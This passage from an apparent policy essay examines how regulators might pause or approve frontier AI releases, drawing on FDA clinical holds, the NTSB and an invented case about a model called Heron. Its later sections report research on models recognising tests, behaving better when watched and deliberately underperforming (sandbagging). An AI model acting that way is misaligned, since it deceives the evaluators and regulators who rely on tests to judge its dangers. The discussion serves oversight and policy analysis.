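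The last argument is about fairness to the developer. Testers who have spent weeks on a finding may be slow to see its faults, so a company should be able to put its case to someone else. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Commons committee says companies are entitled to know what right of challenge they have.

Separating the tester from the decision-maker doesn't strictly require two bodies. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 bars staff who investigate or prosecute a formal case from helping to decide it, even within one agency. Having two bodies also doesn't guarantee a fair hearing. CAISI and BIS were separate in June, and Anthropic still had no hearing before the order. A separate decision-maker helps a company only if that decision-maker has to listen to the company and is free to disagree with the tester.

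California's November proposal would more clearly separate testing a model from stopping it. Licensed private organisations would test models and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. State officials could order an immediate halt if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The order would stay in force while a court reviewed it, unless the developer persuaded the court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

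### Drug trials: thirty days to object

Before an American company gives an experimental drug to people, it sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal test results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives these documents unless the agency objects, so an overworked reviewer can't delay it indefinitely by not responding.

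The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold. It can do this by telephone, and then has up to 30 days to send its reasons in writing. During a full hold, the company may not give the drug to new participants and normally has to stop giving it to existing ones. A partial hold might forbid only the highest dose. The FDA can also impose a hold later in development, for example after a participant falls seriously ill. Once the company has answered every objection, the FDA has 30 days to decide whether the trial can proceed.

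The FDA can put a drug trial on hold if the risk to participants is unreasonable or if the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk, so it doesn't need proof that the drug is dangerous. Lapteva and Pariser (2016) studied about 1,400 applications from a single year and found that the agency had put roughly 9 per cent on hold. The FDA therefore uses the power fairly often without obstructing most research.

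The FDA's example supports having the same body assess evidence and enforce the rules, but it doesn't quite support having that body run the tests too, because companies run most of them. Its experience also shows that deadlines can be risky. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before the FDA's review deadlines went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the analysis, but it's plausible that officials sometimes make bad decisions when they have to meet a deadline.

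Some of this would transfer to AI, but the FDA relies on agreed methods for turning test results into decisions. Its guidance for setting the first human dose is to take the highest dose that did not harm animals, adjust it for body size, and normally divide it by at least ten. Nobody has an equivalent rule for a model that completes a simulated cyberattack in 29 per cent of runs. The Council on Foreign Relations article says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment".

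Even the results of similar tests may not be comparable. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that AISI and CAISI use different methods. It also reports that AISI found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and broke every model's safeguards. If a single jailbreak were enough to justify a hold, AISI could have held all 22 models.

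The comparison also fails on timing. A month's wait at the start adds little to the ten or so years it commonly takes to develop a drug, but a frontier model may be out of date within six months. A human trial also has a clear starting point, the first dose, whereas a model can acquire a dangerous ability halfway through training, when its developer's staff may already be using it.

### Air accidents: an investigator that can't ground aircraft

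Congress separated the NTSB from the Transportation Department in 1974. The department includes the FAA, and an investigator has to be free to conclude that the FAA caused an accident by approving a bad design. This is also a good argument for having separate bodies test and approve AI models. If AISI did both, no other British institution would be well placed to say that AISI had approved a model it should have rejected.

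The Board can't order an airline or a manufacturer to do anything, so it makes recommendations. Federal law gives the Transportation Secretary 90 days to answer each recommendation addressed to the Secretary. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none, and give a timetable for adopting it or detailed reasons for refusing. The recommendations and answers are public. Companies don't have to answer, though many do.

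Since 1967 the NTSB has made more than 15,000 recommendations, and it says recipients have acted acceptably on about four in five. That's impressive for a body that can't compel anyone to act, but the figure includes cases where recipients took a different measure that satisfied the NTSB, and some recommendations take decades to carry out. After a fatal train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB recommended systems that stop trains automatically. Congress didn't require them on the main lines until 2008, after another collision killed 25 people in California, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

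A duty to answer recommendations can also be removed. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts who advise the US nuclear regulator, could recommend a new rule and receive a reply within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the regulator moved in November to abolish this right from February 2027, unless it receives significant objections first. A duty set by statute, such as the duty to answer the NTSB's recommendations, is harder to remove.

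A 90-day deadline for answering recommendations is too long for AI. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 84 days after Mythos 5, so an answer about Mythos 5 could have arrived after its successor was out. NTSB investigators also usually start with a crash, so they know that something went wrong and have to find out why, while an AI evaluator has to persuade people about harm that may never happen. The NTSB can also send its recommendations to the FAA, which can ground aircraft. AISI has no regulator with a similar power over models, and a duty to answer achieves little if the recipient is as unable to act as AISI is.

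### Ten days before a release: an invented example

This example is invented. On 1 June an evaluator reports that Heron, an unreleased model, took control of a simulated water-treatment plant in 6 of 40 attempts with its safeguards off. Heron's developer, Northgate, plans to release it on 11 June and expects to earn £2 million a day from it. Northgate will keep the weights on its own servers. A careful retest would take until 22 June.

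The alarm may be false, perhaps because the people who built the simulation left a password in a file and Heron merely read it. Or the danger may be real, and a customer who got past the safeguards could use Heron to attack a real plant.

If testing is purely advisory, Northgate decides whether to release Heron. It might hold the model back until the retest, as OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, or it might release on time. If it releases and the alarm is false, it loses nothing. If the danger is real, anyone with an account has at least 11 days to exploit it. Even when the retest confirms the danger on 22 June, nobody can make Northgate withdraw the model.

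Suppose a regulator has seven days to answer the report and can clear, restrict or pause the release. If it doesn't respond by 8 June, Northgate may release Heron. The regulator allows only customers whose identity Northgate has checked to use Heron until the retest, which halves Northgate's revenue. If the alarm is false, Northgate loses £1 million a day for 11 days, or £11 million. If the danger is real, fewer people can exploit it, and the regulator can withdraw Heron on 22 June. But the regulator might wrongly believe Northgate's explanation about the password and clear the model. The public would then face the same danger for 11 days as under advisory testing, although the regulator would have published its reasons and could correct the mistake.

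Under prior approval, Northgate can't release Heron until the regulator agrees. The regulator waits for the retest and takes another ten days to decide, so Heron comes out on 2 July, 21 days late. A false alarm costs £42 million. If the danger is real, the public is probably safer than under the other two rules. But Heron might recognise the retest and deliberately underperform. The regulator would then approve a dangerous model, customers might take fewer precautions because of the approval, and the regulator would have to admit its mistake to withdraw that approval.

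| Rule | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory testing | Nothing if Northgate releases on time; up to £22 million if it waits | At least 11 days of open access, and no one can order a withdrawal |
| Answer within seven days | £11 million under a restriction, £22 million under a pause | 11 days of open access if the regulator wrongly clears Heron, then withdrawal |
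| Prior approval | £42 million | Open access from 2 July, with an official approval that customers may trust |

Prior approval also delays models that nobody has raised an alarm about, so its drawbacks are greater than the table shows. For a hosted model, an answer within seven days seems the best of the three options. Rasser similarly wants something between doing nothing and shutting AI down. If Northgate planned to publish Heron's weights, prior approval would look much better, because an order on 22 June could not recover the copies.

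A pause can be worthwhile without overwhelming evidence. Suppose a successful attack would do £1 billion of damage. Waiting for the retest costs £22 million, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of such an attack by more than 22 ÷ 1,000, or 2.2 percentage points. However, the estimates of the damage and the effect of waiting are both largely guesses. Customers also lose something during a pause, while Northgate may recover some of its lost sales later.

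### How reliable does a test have to be?

A test that is good enough to justify a short pause may not be good enough to justify a ban. Suppose that 5 of every 100 frontier models have a certain dangerous ability, and that a test flags 90 per cent of those models but also 10 per cent of the other 95. On average, it will flag 4.5 models that have the ability and 9.5 that don't, so only about 32 per cent of flagged models (4.5 ÷ 14) will have it. That would be a weak basis for permanently taking a model off the market, but ample reason to examine it further before release.

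If a second, equally good test also flags the model, the probability rises to about 81 per cent, provided the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. Running Heron again in the same simulation, with the same password left accessible, would add almost no evidence. A regulator should therefore want a different team to reproduce the result in a different environment before it makes a lasting order.

Test results also depend on chance. Heron succeeded in 15 per cent of its 40 attempts, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 7 to 29 per cent. Even if it had failed all 40, its true rate might still have been 7 per cent, and at that rate an attacker who could try a hundred times would very likely succeed at least once.

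Researchers often leave this uncertainty out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that only 16 per cent of the papers behind them used statistical methods to compare results. Many tests also defined the ability they were meant to measure vaguely or not at all. These were mostly academic benchmarks, and government testers may well do better, but a company's lawyers would still ask whether AISI's tests had the same flaws. The Ada Lovelace Institute also warned in 2024 that developers could game evaluations (ITPro, *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*).

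A harder problem is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) mixed transcripts of tests with transcripts of real use and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large international group of experts, said it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

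A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and one model's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the researchers also found that models behaved better when they thought someone was testing them, so part of the improvement may not have been real.

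AISI and its collaborators studied deliberate underperformance in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained some models to hide their abilities on certain tasks, and another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. The most effective method was to train the suspect model briefly on a correct example of the task, which tended to bring out the hidden ability. A tester needs deep access to a model to do this.

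Test recognition weakens some results more than others. If a model writes a working attack during a test, it has the ability, whether or not it recognized the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability or be hiding it. Results about a model's intentions are uncertain in both directions, since a model might behave well because it is being watched, or attack a company because it recognizes that the company is simulated. The best basis for an order is therefore evidence that a model *can* do something dangerous, while a clean result does little to justify an approval.

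A court would probably accept imperfect tests if the regulator was open about their limits. American judges expect an agency to explain how its evidence supports its decision, but they don't expect it to be certain. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said judges should be especially deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its area of expertise. A regulator that merely forwarded AISI's conclusion would have a weaker claim to that deference than one whose own staff had checked the work. So a separate regulator would still need some technical experts, though not enough to repeat every test. It would also need the full test record, including failed runs, the settings used and any help the testers gave the model.

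The FDA can put a clinical trial on hold for lack of information. A similar power could be useful when testers can't tell whether an AI model is dangerous, as reportedly happened with OpenAI's Astra. The regulator could pause the release for a few weeks and require the access needed for a better test. The pause would need a firm limit because no test can rule out every hidden ability, so a regulator allowed to wait for certainty could block a release indefinitely.
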